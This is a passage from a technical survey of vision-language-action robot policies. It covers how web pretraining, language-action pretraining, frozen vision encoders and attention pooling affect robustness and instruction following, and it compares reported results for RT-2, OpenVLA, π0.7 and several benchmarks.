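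Insulation and web data therefore have partly the same effect, since each improved language following. Web data mattered most when a mobile robot had to put away objects that were absent from its training data. The action tokens also matter, since a policy trained with simple bins instead of FAST did better than one trained on continuous movements alone, but not as well as one trained with FAST.

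This evidence is limited because Physical Intelligence tested its own models, with ten trials per task. On another set of real-robot tasks, with objects and places not in the training data, the insulated policy scored 0.55, π0 0.49 and the token-only policy 0.45, each with a margin of 0.09. On LIBERO's four main suites, the insulated policy succeeded in an average of 94.3% of trials and π0 in 94.2%. One would expect such similar results if a policy can treat LIBERO's fixed instructions as labels.

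### Changing what the model learns before fine-tuning

The methods above limit the damage that robot training does to a backbone that has never controlled a robot. Another approach is to train the backbone on robot data earlier, ideally while it is still learning from the web. The 12-billion-parameter version of RT-2 did this to a small extent, because its backbone had already trained on robot images with questions about planning, though not on movements. It matched the 55-billion-parameter version on unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, but the two backbones also differed in other ways. A more recent method, LAP, comes closer to this approach by training a vision-language model to describe small movements in words, such as shifting the gripper in some direction.

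Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LA4VLA*, removed images from part of the robot training. They first measured how much an ordinary policy depends on images. They trained a small VLA on short movements with instructions such as "move upward to approach the target", then changed the image while keeping the instruction and the robot's state fixed. In 100 tests per condition, the gripper ended up on the instructed side 98% of the time with the original image, 63% with no image and 66% with an unrelated image of the same scene. With an image from a movement in the opposite direction, the rate was 35%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

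A blank image is unfamiliar to a policy that has always had a real one, which may explain part of the first drop. It doesn't explain the last result, where the image made the arm depart from its instruction.

Lin and colleagues blame an imbalance in the data. One demonstration may contain hundreds of images, each paired with a movement, but only one instruction. They had a vision-language model propose how to cut 9,560 demonstrations into short pieces, each with one simple movement and a plain description of it. Human checkers kept 33,116 of the 56,899 pieces. In language-action pretraining, the policy learns to predict the movement from the description and the robot's joint positions, with the image blanked out. It then trains with images on the tasks it will perform.

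As a control, the researchers pretrained the same network on the same pieces with the images restored. The table shows average success rates in LIBERO, in MetaWorld (another simulated benchmark), and on a real robot arm.

| Pretraining on the short pieces | MetaWorld | LIBERO | Real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7% | 92.9% | 38.3% |
| With images | 79.8% | 94.4% | 48.3% |
| Without images | 83.0% | 95.3% | 81.7% |
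| Both kinds mixed | 87.5% | 95.8% | 83.3% |

The real-arm tasks directly test whether a policy follows the instruction. The robot had to press one of four buttons, put a book in one of three places on a shelf, or set a drink down in one of nine squares, and the starting scene was the same whichever target the instruction named. The policy pretrained without images completed 49 of its 60 trials, and the one pretrained with images completed 29 of 60.

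Those scores still don't separate choosing the wrong target from mishandling the right one. The policy without pretraining placed the book correctly in only 15% of trials. A policy that chose a place at random but always inserted the book cleanly would have succeeded a third of the time, so much of that failure was probably lack of skill. The method also can't teach a policy what a button looks like, because it links words such as "lower" and "left" to movements. The policy still needs images to find its target.

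*Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) focuses on the backbone's internal features, or representation. In its approach, called continued pretraining, a vision-language model trains on data from many robots before fine-tuning for a particular task. Only the backbone carries over, and each user attaches a new action head, the part of the network that outputs movements. In pilot experiments, a backbone pretrained with one continuous head did well when fine-tuned with the same kind of head, but poorly with two others. The backbone had apparently stored what it learned about movement in a form that only that kind of head could easily use.

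The resulting model, VLAct, has three heads trained together on one backbone with their losses summed, so the backbone needs features useful to more than one head. Training also includes image captions, and the vision encoder and the lower half of the language layers stay frozen until fine-tuning. This partial freezing improved later success by 3.7% on LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with altered scenes and instructions, and by 3.4% on tasks for a two-armed robot.

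VLAct, trained on a fifth of the available demonstrations, succeeded in 49.5% of trials on a simulated humanoid that was not in its pretraining data. Nvidia's GR00T-N1.6, trained on all the demonstrations, succeeded in 47.6%. These success rates don't show whether the backbone represents the instruction better or makes movements easier to learn.

### Which parts come from the web

In both designs, the vision encoder and language model started with weights trained on web data, which let them tell a spoon from a fork and match each to its name. Training on robot data then adjusted many of those weights. To measure what web pretraining contributes, Black and colleagues trained a version of π0 without it. That version followed commands much less accurately. When a person guided it through a task with detailed instructions, π0 did better, but the version without pretraining gained nothing overall.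 That version was also about a seventh of π0's size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining.

The policies learned their movements only from robot data. Web data does not teach a model that the number 166 in a certain position means "move 3 cm forward." π0's action expert, which has about 9% of the policy's weights, is not trained on web images. Brohan and colleagues found that RT-2 did not gain new movements from its web data and did badly at wiping with a towel or grasping an object by its handle. In one test it moved to the correct object, a pen, but the pen rolled off the table, which is a capability failure.

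The link between the backbone and the expert also comes mainly from robot data, since the demonstrations determine which of the backbone's features steer the arm. Insulation keeps the expert from degrading those features, but it doesn't ensure that the expert uses the right ones. Driess and colleagues report that even their insulated policies sometimes ignore instructions, probably because of correlations in the training data. π0.5 was also trained with insulation, and it scored near zero on new LIBERO tasks in *APT*.

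## Which visual representations make manipulation policies robust

Researchers can study a policy's vision encoder separately from language and action. They usually freeze several pretrained encoders, then use a few demonstrations of a single task to train the same kind of small network on each encoder's features (the lists of numbers it produces). They then change the lighting, surface texture or objects lying around, and run the policies again without further training.

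The small network learns by imitation. If φ is the frozen encoder, o the camera image, p the position of the robot's own joints or gripper, and a the demonstrated movement, training adjusts the network π to reduce

loss = average of ‖π(φ(o), p) − a‖²

The right way to open a microwave doesn't depend on the direction of the light. If the policy π succeeds less often when the light moves, the visual features have changed in a way the policy can't handle.

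### Fifteen encoders in altered scenes

Burns, Witzel and colleagues (2023) ran this experiment in *What Makes Pre-Trained Visual Representations Successful for Robust Manipulation?*, using 15 encoders and ten tasks in two simulators. In FrankaKitchen, a robot arm opened a microwave, opened two kinds of cabinet, turned a knob and switched on a light. In MetaWorld, it put a ring on a peg, moved an object between bins, pushed a button, opened a drawer and hammered a nail. They trained 60 policies per encoder, one for each combination of task, camera angle (two) and random seed (three), with ten demonstrations per policy. They tested each policy in its training scene and in ten altered scenes with different lighting, different textures, or one, three or nine extra household objects.

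Four of the encoders came from research on robot control: R3M, VIP and two versions of MVP. Most of the others were trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs, some with the labels and some without.

In the training scenes, R3M and VIP clearly outperformed the standard ImageNet encoders. In the altered scenes, the best of the four encoders designed for control ranked seventh out of 15. DINO, which learns from ImageNet photographs without their labels, did better than R3M, MVP or VIP under every kind of change except extra objects in MetaWorld. The smaller MVP encoder's average success fell from 39.9% in the training scenes to 6.6% in the altered ones.

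Model size, dataset size and the relevance of the training images to manipulation don't explain this ranking. The larger MVP encoder was trained on 4.5 million images, many of them showing hands at work, yet it did worse in altered scenes than an encoder a quarter its size trained to classify ImageNet photographs. DINOv2 was trained on 142 million images and also did worse than its predecessor, DINO.

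Network design made some difference to robustness. Six of the seven most robust encoders were vision transformers, which combine image patches through attention. Burns and colleagues also compared vision transformers with ResNets, an older design that applies small filters across the image in many layers. With the same pretraining, the transformer was much more robust in two comparisons and about equal in the third.

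They also suspect that altering images during pretraining matters. DINO learns to give matching features to different crops of the same photograph, some of them recoloured or blurred, which resembles training under changed lighting. R3M and VIP used only random crops, and MVP used no alterations. But these encoders differ in several other ways, and the transformer trained to classify ImageNet beat R3M and MVP with only crops and mirror images.

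### Attention that separates objects from background

The best predictor of robustness was how well a vision transformer's attention picked out objects. These transformers have an extra position that collects a summary of the whole image. At the last attention layer, Burns and colleagues recorded how much this position drew on each patch, averaged over the layer's parallel attention heads. They enlarged the resulting map to the size of the image, converted it into a mask that marks some pixels as object, and compared it with outlines that people had drawn in PASCAL VOC, a standard set of photographs. The score is the Jaccard index:

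J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Here A is the area the mask marks and B is the area inside the human-drawn outline. Suppose a dog covers 40 patches of a picture and the mask marks 50 patches, 30 of them on the dog. The two areas share 30 patches and together cover 60, so J = 30/60 = 0.5. A perfect mask scores 1. The measure needs no robot data or additional training.

Across the ten vision transformers, a higher Jaccard index correlated strongly with higher success in altered scenes, both in a linear fit and in a comparison of ranks. The encoders with the highest scores also kept the highest success as the number of extra objects grew, although attention that favours objects could have made the policy easier to distract.

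Burns and colleagues tested three other possible predictors of robustness. Success in the training scene was positively related to success elsewhere, with large exceptions such as the smaller MVP encoder. ImageNet accuracy, measured by training a simple classifier on the frozen features, was a poor predictor for vision transformers. Shape bias is how often a classifier goes by shape when shape and texture conflict, as in a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin. It was also a poor predictor for vision transformers, but it did seem to predict robustness among ResNets.

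The comparison with ImageNet accuracy and shape bias is uneven because both measures require a trained classifier, and none was available for five of the encoders, including all four from robot control. That left seven transformers and three ResNets, too few ResNets for a strong correlation to mean much. The missing transformers included the smaller MVP encoder, whose collapse would have affected any trend.

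On a real two-armed robot, the researchers trained policies on 50 demonstrations of picking up a screwdriver, starting the vision encoder from the weights of either MVP or MoCo v3, an ImageNet encoder with a high Jaccard index. With changed lighting and new screwdriver positions, the MoCo policy succeeded in four of ten trials and the MVP policy in none. The MVP policy failed to locate the screwdriver, while the MoCo policy found it reliably but often gripped it badly. Ten trials per policy is limited evidence, and the new positions tested more than robustness to appearance.

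### Video of human hands, photographs and random weights

The case for robot-specific encoders rests on egocentric video, filmed by a camera that a person wears. It shows hands reaching for and gripping objects, from more varied viewpoints and in less tidy scenes than ImageNet has. The largest collection, Ego4D, supplies most of the frames for three well-known encoders:

| Encoder | How it learns |
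|---|---|
| R3M | Frames close together in time get similar features, clips match their written descriptions, and a penalty keeps most features near zero |
| MVP | The network reconstructs hidden patches of an image, using Ego4D, other videos of hands and ImageNet |
| VC-1 | The network reconstructs hidden patches in a mixture of Ego4D, other manipulation and navigation data, and ImageNet |

Earlier studies found that such encoders help policies learn from fewer demonstrations, but tested them in scenes very similar to the training scenes. *Attentive Feature Aggregation* (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos et al., 2025) compared 14 frozen encoders and found the same strength in unchanged MetaWorld scenes, where R3M was one of the two best, with success close to 80%. The other was VFS, which learned from ordinary video, so the advantage probably comes from learning how scenes change over time. But in scenes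 with different lighting and table textures, R3M was among the weaker encoders.

Tsagkas and colleagues made both VC-1 and an encoder trained to reconstruct hidden patches of ImageNet photographs much more robust by changing how the policy combined their features. They concluded that the reconstruction method mattered more for robustness than whether the images came from photographs or video.

Some policies don't use a pretrained encoder. Tsagkas and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Hansen and others, in which networks trained from scratch on altered versions of their training images were competitive with pretrained ones. Earlier results from reinforcement learning suggest when training from scratch works. *Pre-Trained Image Encoder for Generalizable Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Xue and colleagues, 2022) compared agents that used features from an early layer of a frozen ImageNet ResNet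 with several agents trained from scratch. The table shows scores on a simulated manipulation task before and after the researchers recoloured the arm and its platform.

| Agent | Original colours | Both recoloured |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch, with images shifted slightly in training | 204 | 0.8 |
| From scratch, with stronger alterations suited to the task | 124 | 36 |
| Frozen ImageNet encoder | 199 | 44 |

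The second and third agents had overlapping margins of error after the change, so strong image alterations in training nearly closed the gap in robustness, though they lowered performance in the original colours. The frozen encoder's agent was also trained on strongly altered images, so pretraining alone doesn't explain its result. In other simulated tasks with moving video behind the agent, the frozen encoder did about as well as the best methods trained from scratch when the video was mild, but 55% better on average when it was drastic. Image alterations may be enough when designers can anticipate the change, while a pretrained encoder helps more with unfamiliar changes.

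### How the policy combines the features

Many policies pool the features of all the image patches into one short list, most simply by averaging them. If a small box covers 6 of 196 patches, it contributes only 3% of the average, while a new object covering 20 patches contributes 10%. The new object can therefore change the policy's input more than the box does.

Tsagkas and colleagues replaced the standard summary with attentive pooling. They trained a list of numbers q, called a query, along with the policy. The pooling layer compares q with a key k_i computed from each patch and averages the patches' values v_i using the resulting weights:

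w_i = exp(q·k_i / √d) / Σ_j exp(q·k_j / √d)
pooled features = Σ_i w_i v_i

Here d is the length of a key. If the score inside the exponential is 4 for each of the six box patches and 0 elsewhere, the box gets 63% of the total weight and the new object about 4%. This works only if the new object doesn't also match the query.

The researchers trained policies on ten MetaWorld tasks, using 25 demonstrations per task and five random seeds. Attentive pooling raised average success in the original scenes only slightly, from 63.1% to 66.4%. In altered scenes it tripled success for several encoders, including VC-1 and VIP, but didn't help CLIP or a transformer trained to classify ImageNet images. Spatial softmax, a common alternative that reduces each feature to its average position in the image, helped a little in the original scenes but usually did worse than the standard summary in altered ones.

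Success in altered scenes correlated with the share of attention on the robot and the objects it handles (0.81). It correlated negatively (−0.87) with the entropy of the attention maps, which is high when attention is spread thinly over the image. These correlations use attention on the robot's own scenes, whereas Burns and colleagues measured each encoder's attention on ordinary photographs before any robot training. The pooling experiment is stronger evidence that attention matters, because it changed the attention and kept the encoder fixed.

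The effect also appeared on a real robot that had to put a small blue box into a tin. Its policy used frozen features from DINOv3, a later version of DINOv2. Adding everyday objects to the scene lowered the policy's score from 87.5% to 17.5% without attentive pooling, but only from 85% to 75% with it. Each score comes from 20 trials, with half a point for picking up the box and half for placing it.

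Wang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Localized Visual Feature Aggregation via Focus Pooling for Visuomotor Policies* that policies should also use features from an earlier layer. Their ResNet reduces a 76-pixel-wide image to a 10 by 10 grid halfway through and a 3 by 3 grid at the end, where a small object can blur into its surroundings. Their method, FocusPool, pools the finer grid with a query that depends on the gripper's position and opening, and updates that query in several steps. With 100 demonstrations per task, it averaged 52.7% on six simulated tasks, compared with 36.0% for attentive pooling on the last layer. Previous pooling methods did worse on the finer grid than on the later layers.

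These trials didn't change the scenes' appearance, so they show that FocusPool learns well from few demonstrations, not that it is robust. They also limit the case for freezing, because attentive pooling with a frozen encoder had almost no success on these tasks. Wang and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the encoder for that comparison. The tasks involve long sequences or widely varying object positions, which may demand more precise features than the MetaWorld tasks do.

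### Encoders inside vision-language-action models

A VLA usually inherits its vision encoder from the vision-language model it starts from. According to *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), π0 uses SigLIP, which, like CLIP, was trained on images paired with text, and OpenVLA combines SigLIP with DINOv2. The combination is meant to capture both what objects are called and more precise information about their shape and position.

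Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM4VLA*, attached the same small action network to nine vision-language models, fine-tuned each one on robot data, and tested the resulting policies on three simulated benchmarks. Calvin tests a policy in a scene it hasn't seen, SimplerEnv tests policies trained on real-robot images, and the third benchmark was LIBERO's Long suite. Models that answered questions about images better also completed more tasks in a row on Calvin, but they did not do better on the other two benchmarks. Kosmos-2, the smallest model, had the highest success rate on SimplerEnv.

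Freezing the vision encoder caused large losses, but freezing the layer that turns words into numbers made little difference. In *Decoupling Vision, Language, and Action for Efficient Multi-Task Robot Policies*, Sun, Liang and colleagues (2026) found a similar loss in a policy with separate vision and language encoders, which they tested on 18 tasks in RoboCasa's simulated kitchens.

| Study | Vision encoder | Test | Frozen | Fine-tuned |
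|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | From PaliGemma | Calvin, tasks completed out of 5 | 0.50 | 3.51 |
| Zhang and colleagues | From PaliGemma | SimplerEnv | 13.3% | 55.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues | From Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | Calvin, tasks completed out of 5 | 2.82 | 4.06 |
| Sun and colleagues | DINOv3 | RoboCasa | 32.6% | 55.6% |

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the frozen features lacked experience with simulated images. They trained Qwen3-VL to predict robot movements, written as FAST tokens, from real photographs, then turned it into a policy with a frozen vision encoder. SimplerEnv success stayed at about 28% when this extra stage trained only the language part, but rose to 45.7% when it also trained the vision encoder. Since the extra images were real, the features had probably lacked information about control instead. Pretraining was still valuable,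 because VLAs of this kind collapsed on Calvin and SimplerEnv when trained from scratch. Other networks did well from scratch on single tasks, possibly because they were far smaller.

The choice of starting encoder seems to matter much less once researchers fine-tune it. In Sun and colleagues' comparison, two DINOv3 encoders, SigLIP and the vision encoder of Qwen3-VL all scored between 51.8% and 55.6%. They trained each version once, so the order within that range may be chance. Zeng and She (2026) found in *Encoder Winners Do Not Reliably Transfer Across VLA Backbone Scale* that the best encoder can also depend on the rest of the model. SigLIP gave the smallest errors in a small VLA, while in π0.5 a small DINOv2 encoder was ahead on one LIBERO suite and nearly tied with two other encoders on another suite. They measured how closely the predicted movements matched recorded ones, not whether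 the robot completed a task. Their method of attaching an encoder also raised the error by about half in the small model and lowered it by about half in π0.5.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of lighting or texture, as LIBERO-Plus does for VLAs, so it is unclear whether the Jaccard index still predicts robustness after heavy fine-tuning. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned their encoders in FrankaKitchen with 25 demonstrations, and the encoders not made for manipulation still did better than those that were.

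### One task per policy

Burns et al., Tsagkas et al. and Wang et al. all trained a separate policy for each task. A policy trained only to open a microwave receives no instruction and has no other task to choose. The experiments can therefore show whether it still opens the microwave under different lighting, but not whether it would open the cabinet if asked.

Sun and colleagues trained one policy on all 18 tasks, so it had to choose which one to do. When they removed the instruction but kept the same vision encoder, success fell from 55.6% to 11.3%, and the policy did one of the tasks available in the scene at random. Good visual features had helped it carry out the tasks, but it needed the instruction to select the right one. All the objects and tasks in the trials had appeared in the demonstrations.

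Attention on the right object also doesn't show which goal a policy learned. In the real-robot test with the blue box, the box was the target in every demonstration, so a policy that learned to pick up the box and one that learned to pick up blue things would make the same movements and attend to the same object. A test similar to the one in which maze agents preferred a yellow gem to a red line could distinguish the two goals by placing a red box beside a blue sponge and recording which one the gripper reaches first.

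## Following instructions about objects and tasks not in the robot data

Web pretraining could help a robot recognize objects that no demonstration included, such as a toy octopus. It could also help the robot understand unfamiliar wording, such as a request for something to eat soup with, or make movements that nobody demonstrated. The evidence is strongest for recognizing objects and fairly good for understanding new wording. New movements seem to depend mostly on varied robot data.

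### Recognizing a new object

Brohan and colleagues gave the first large demonstration of this ability in 2023, with about 6,000 trials of RT-2 and its competitors. The training data came from 13 robots that spent 17 months in an office kitchen picking things up, knocking them over and opening drawers. Four other policies learned from the same data. The most useful comparison is with RT-1, which has 35 million parameters and no vision-language model.

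More than 280 test tasks changed the objects, the background or the place, and each kind of change had an easy and a hard version. For a new place, the easy version was a kitchen sink and the hard one an office desk with monitors. The table shows the percentage of successful trials, with the easy version first.

| Policy | Familiar tasks | New objects | New backgrounds | New places | Average over new conditions |
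|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-2, 55 billion parameters | 91 | 70 / 62 | 96 / 48 | 63 / 35 | 62 |
| RT-2, 12 billion parameters | 93 | 84 / 76 | 75 / 71 | 36 / 33 | 62 |
| MOO | 75 | 58 / 48 | 38 / 41 | 19 / 3 | 35 |
| RT-1 | 92 | 31 / 43 | 71 / 9 | 26 / 14 | 32 |
| R3M encoder | 45 | 32 / 14 | 13 / 9 | 0 / 2 | 12 |
| VC-1 encoder | 63 | 34 / 10 | 13 / 3 | 0 / 0 | 10 |

RT-1 matched RT-2 on familiar tasks but succeeded only about half as often in new conditions. RT-2 is far larger, so this comparison alone doesn't show that web data caused the gap. The ablation already described, which trained the same network with and without pretraining, is better evidence.

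The categories overlap somewhat. The hard backgrounds also came with new objects, such as a wristwatch and an egg separator, which may be why RT-1 fell from 71% on easy backgrounds to 9% on hard ones. RT-1 did better with hard new objects than with easy ones. All the hard instructions asked the robot to pick something up, while six of the ten easy ones asked it to move one object near another, which requires it to identify both.

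In MOO, a separate vision-language model finds the named object and marks it with one coloured pixel in the camera image, and a policy based on RT-1 acts on the marked image. MOO did better than RT-1 on new objects but worse on familiar tasks. Part of the advantage RT-2 gets from web knowledge therefore seems to come from locating the named object.

In *OpenVLA* (2024), researchers from Stanford, Berkeley and several other institutions compared their 7-billion-parameter model with RT-2-X, a 55-billion-parameter version of RT-2 trained on data from many kinds of robot. Each model attempted 29 tasks on two robots, in 230 trials. OpenVLA's success rate was 16.5 percentage points higher overall, though the two models did about equally well on one of the robots. OpenVLA had trained on 970,000 demonstrations and RT-2-X on 350,000, and the OpenVLA researchers had also cleaned their data more carefully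 and combined two vision encoders. Because of these differences, OpenVLA's higher success rate doesn't show that it benefited more from web pretraining.

The same tests included two small policies trained from scratch, RT-1-X and Octo. They often reached for the wrong object when others were nearby, and sometimes waved the arm aimlessly.

RT-2-X stayed ahead of OpenVLA in one category, which the researchers called semantic generalization. The four tasks in this category involved objects or instructions absent from the demonstrations, such as putting a wind-up skull in a drying rack or taking grapes out of a pot. The researchers had expected this result because RT-2-X had more web pretraining and kept training on web data alongside robot data, while OpenVLA's last training stage used robot data alone.

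Still, the category contains only 40 trials per policy, and some of its tasks also test grasping. One task was to lift a roll of tape, and most policies struggled to grasp the ring shape, often driving the gripper into the hole. This capability failure lowers the score even if the policy recognized the tape.

### Following new wording

Brohan and colleagues also wrote 38 instructions that called for knowledge absent from the robot data. Some named a symbol, such as a heart that the robot had to push a can onto. Others needed some reasoning, such as moving an apple to the cup of the same colour, or were in German, French or Spanish. The rest asked the robot to move a can to a particular person, such as Taylor Swift or a man with white hair. Four policies each tried every instruction five times, one after another in the same conditions.

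| Policy | Symbols | Reasoning | People | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-2, 55 billion parameters | 82% | 46% | 53% | 60% |
| RT-2, 12 billion parameters | 36% | 43% | 43% | 40% |
| RT-1 | 16% | 16% | 20% | 17% |
| VC-1 encoder | 11% | 10% | 13% | 11% |

No demonstration had used a heart or a face as a target, so a habit learned from the robot data can't easily explain these successes. RT-1's 17% gives a rough idea of how often a policy succeeds without the web knowledge. Smaller differences in the table are weaker evidence. For example, the 12-billion-parameter model did better on arithmetic, 35% to 25%, which Brohan and colleagues attributed to its different pretraining. But each model had only 20 arithmetic trials, so the difference amounts to two trials.

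After a few hundred more training steps, the smaller RT-2 could also write a short plan before moving. When told "I'm hungry", it planned to pick up a chocolate bar. Brohan and colleagues reported examples of these plans but no success rates.

Testing a policy with new words shows whether it understands an instruction, but not always whether it follows one when the scene suggests something else. The OpenVLA team tested this with a form of target replacement. They used the same starting scene, with an eggplant, a red bottle and a pot, and asked for the eggplant in some trials and the bottle in others. The demonstrations recorded at that sink included putting an eggplant in a pot, but not a bottle. A policy that always fetched the eggplant would succeed in five of the ten trials, so a score of 50% could come from habit alone. The team gave half a point for moving towards the correct object,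 which partly separates choosing the target from gripping it. OpenVLA did better than RT-2-X on the three tasks of this kind.

The choice of pretrained model also affected which object the robot went for. In early experiments for OpenVLA, policies built on two vision-language models, IDEFICS-1 and LLaVA, did about equally well when the scene held one object. On five tasks that required choosing the right object among several, the LLaVA policy's success rate was 35 percentage points higher. A policy built on a third model, Prismatic, did roughly 10 points better than the LLaVA policy on both kinds of task, and the team used Prismatic for OpenVLA. The robot data can't explain these differences because they were the same for all three policies.

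Robot data still helped policies follow instructions. The team fine-tuned several policies on 10 to 150 demonstrations of each new task. Diffusion Policy, which is trained from scratch, matched or beat OpenVLA on narrow tasks with a single instruction, such as putting a carrot in a bowl. OpenVLA did better when the instruction determined which of several objects to move. Performance on these more varied tasks fell when the team fine-tuned Prismatic directly, without first training it on the 970,000 earlier demonstrations.

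### What π0.7 adds to the instruction

The newer policy π0.7 receives much more than a sentence. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe this successor to π0.5 from Physical Intelligence, which ran all the tests of it reported here. π0.7 has about 5 billion parameters, and it learns to predict the demonstrated movements a from the observations o and a prompt C by maximizing

average of log π(a | o, C)

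In the company's earlier policies, C was a short description of the task. In π0.7 it can also include the current step, pictures of that step's goal, and labels for how well and how fast the robot did the task. A prompt for peeling vegetables might give the step "pick up the peeler", a quality of 5 out of 5 and a label for "no mistake". Training randomly leaves out most of these parts, so the policy can also work without them.

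The labels, which the researchers call episode metadata, let the policy learn from poor demonstrations and failures. Without them, a policy trained on good and bad attempts at the same task learns to imitate a mixture of both. Ai and colleagues showed this by training eight policies to fold laundry, using the best 30%, 50%, 80% or all of their data, with and without labels. The policies with labels kept improving with more data, while those without could get worse.

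People also mark where a robot performed the wrong step. At test time, the researchers always ask the policy for the highest quality and no mistakes. This may reduce the risk that the policy learns to go for the wrong object because some of its demonstrations did, though Ai and colleagues didn't test that separately.

The goal pictures, called subgoal images, come from a separate 14-billion-parameter image model with its own web pretraining. From the current camera view and the step, it generates an image of what the scene should look like a few seconds later, and it produces a new one at least every four seconds. The policy then infers the movement that leads from the current view to the generated one. This gives web knowledge a second way to reach the robot. If the instruction is to pick up the fruit on the largest plate, the image model can identify that fruit and draw the arm holding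 it. But if it drew the wrong fruit, the policy would presumably still complete the movement and pick up the wrong fruit.

Ai and colleagues tested π0.5, π0.6 and π0.7 on plain requests, such as "pick up the spoon", and on unusual ones, such as asking for an object to eat soup with. All three models handled the plain requests. π0.7 did much better than the older two on the unusual ones, and the subgoal images improved its performance further.

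Two other tests address goals more directly, because the instructions contradicted routines in the training data. Robots clearing a table in the data always put trash in the trash bin and dishes in a dish bin, and the researchers asked for the reverse. They also asked the robot to move food from the microwave to the fridge, though the data only showed food moving the other way. A policy that repeated the routine instead of following the instruction would still put the dishes in the dish bin. The older models struggled on both tests. π0.7 did significantly better, but it needed the subgoal images to succeed on the microwave task.

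These two tasks use familiar pick-and-place movements, so they mostly test whether the robot follows the instruction. They are good evidence that a policy can override a habit from its data, but they cover only two habits, which the developer chose.

### Composing a new movement

Brohan and colleagues reported that RT-2 gained no new movements from its web data, and they suspected this was because the demonstrations covered too narrow a range of skills.

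Google's *Speaking robot*, a blog post about RT-2, went further, claiming that the model has an idea of how to throw away trash although it had "never been trained to take that action". The two statements are compatible if throwing away trash means recognizing a banana peel as trash and then using movements from the demonstrations, which included putting objects into containers.

π0.7 provides more evidence of new movements. Ai and colleagues asked it to wipe a pair of headphones, spin a desk fan, scoop rice into a cooker and press the plunger of a French press. They had collected no robot data for any of these tasks, and π0.7 could do them without further training. Wiping is one of the things that RT-2 did badly.

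π0.7 seems to need training on many kinds of robot movement before it can combine them in new ways. In an ablation, the researchers trained one version without the 20% of robot data that had the greatest variety of tasks, and another without a random 20%. Both versions had the same amount of data and the same web pretraining. The version without the varied data did much worse on new tasks, while the other performed close to the full model.

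π0.7 could also transfer a skill from one robot to another. Physical Intelligence had collected most of its shirt-folding data on a small two-armed robot and none on the UR5e, a larger and heavier pair of arms. π0.7 folded shirts on the UR5e in 80% of trials. Ten experienced human operators, who had also never folded shirts with that robot, succeeded in 80.6%. The humans completed slightly more of the task on average, 90.9% against 85.6%.

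The policy also changed its technique on the UR5e. People steering the small robot tilt the gripper to press the cloth against the table, but π0.7 gripped the cloth from straight above, which suits the UR5e's longer arms better. Ai and colleagues describe this as an emergent strategy. It may be a recombination of learned skills, since the policy had been trained on other UR5e tasks, such as putting things in a backpack, and could have learned from them how the robot's arms usually reach for objects.

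Longer tasks needed a person's help. Cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer involves several stages and takes up to five minutes, and according to Ai and colleagues, asking π0.7 to do the whole task would not work. A person instead coached the robot by saying each step aloud, such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer". With coaching, π0.7 did far better than earlier models at loading the air fryer, emptying it and toasting a bagel.

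The researchers then trained a second policy on the coach's sentences to give π0.7 its steps, without recording any new movements. On five tasks, the robot did roughly as well with this policy as it had with live coaching, but the plan still came from a person. Although π0.7's web pretraining presumably included many descriptions of cooking, the model couldn't turn that knowledge into a sequence of steps for the robot by itself.

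Ai and colleagues acknowledge that π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks in its training data, but only 60 to 80% of the time on new tasks or on familiar tasks with a new robot. They also say they can't be sure which tasks are new, because the dataset is so large that a related skill may appear under another label or as part of another task. Human videos and outside robot data did include similar kitchen appliances. The researchers kept the robot's own recordings from their generalization tests out of the training data, which rules out one kind of leak.

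Physical Intelligence was less cautious in its public announcement, *π0.7* (2026), where it wrote of "tasks that were never seen in its training data". Ai and colleagues argue that the distinction matters little in practice, because they define generalization as recombining known skills. That is fair if the aim is a useful robot. The distinction matters more for understanding where the ability comes from, since success on a task that went unnoticed in the data shows only that the policy remembers it.

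### Tests by other laboratories

The RT-2, OpenVLA and π0.7 results all come from the teams that built the models. *X2Real* (2026), a simulated benchmark, points out that results are hard to compare across laboratories because they use different robots, rooms and procedures. Real trials are also slow, which limits how many versions of a policy anyone can test.

In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and Lee, 2025), evaluators at seven academic institutions compared seven policies in pairs on the same type of robot arm, in more than 600 trials. The evaluators chose their own tasks and surroundings, which makes it harder for a developer to tune a policy to the test. Pertsch is also an author of the π0.7 paper, so the project isn't entirely separate from the developers.

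Testing in simulation is cheaper than testing on real robots. Nvidia's *RoboLab* (2026) has 120 simulated tasks that test visual, procedural and relational skills at three levels of difficulty. *RoboLab* argues that many existing benchmarks overlap so much with the training data that a high score means little. This criticism would apply to LIBERO, where policies train and test on the same instructions.

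*RoboDojo* (2026) combines 42 simulated tasks with 18 real ones. It has five categories, called Generalization, Precision, Long-Horizon, Memory and Open. *XPolicyLab* (2026), which introduces software for running many different policies under one procedure, includes the simulated ranking of 4 August 2026. These are its first seven places:

| Policy | Score, with credit for partial progress | Tasks completed |
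|---|---|---|
| G0.5 | 20.23 | 14.88% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 20.07 | 13.93% |
| Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA | 13.07 | 8.80% |
| Spatial Forcing | 12.38 | 8.04% |
| π0.5 | 11.41 | 6.91% |
| InternVLA-A1.5 | 11.15 | 7.14% |
| VLAct | 10.66 | 7.60% |

Even the best policy completed fewer than one attempt in six. VLAct, the model with three action heads, completed more tasks than π0.5 but ranked lower because it made less partial progress. π0.7 isn't among these seven, so the table doesn't test its developer's figures of 60 to 80%, which also come from different tasks on real robots. Outside tests may become easier, because on 13 October 2026 Physical Intelligence opened a trial service that lets customers fine-tune its latest models and run them on their own robots.

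Like LIBERO's success check, the ranking shows little about which goal a policy pursued. Evaluators would also have to record which object the robot reached for, as the OpenVLA team did by giving half a point for moving towards the correct one.

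## Memorized movements and failure when the scene changes

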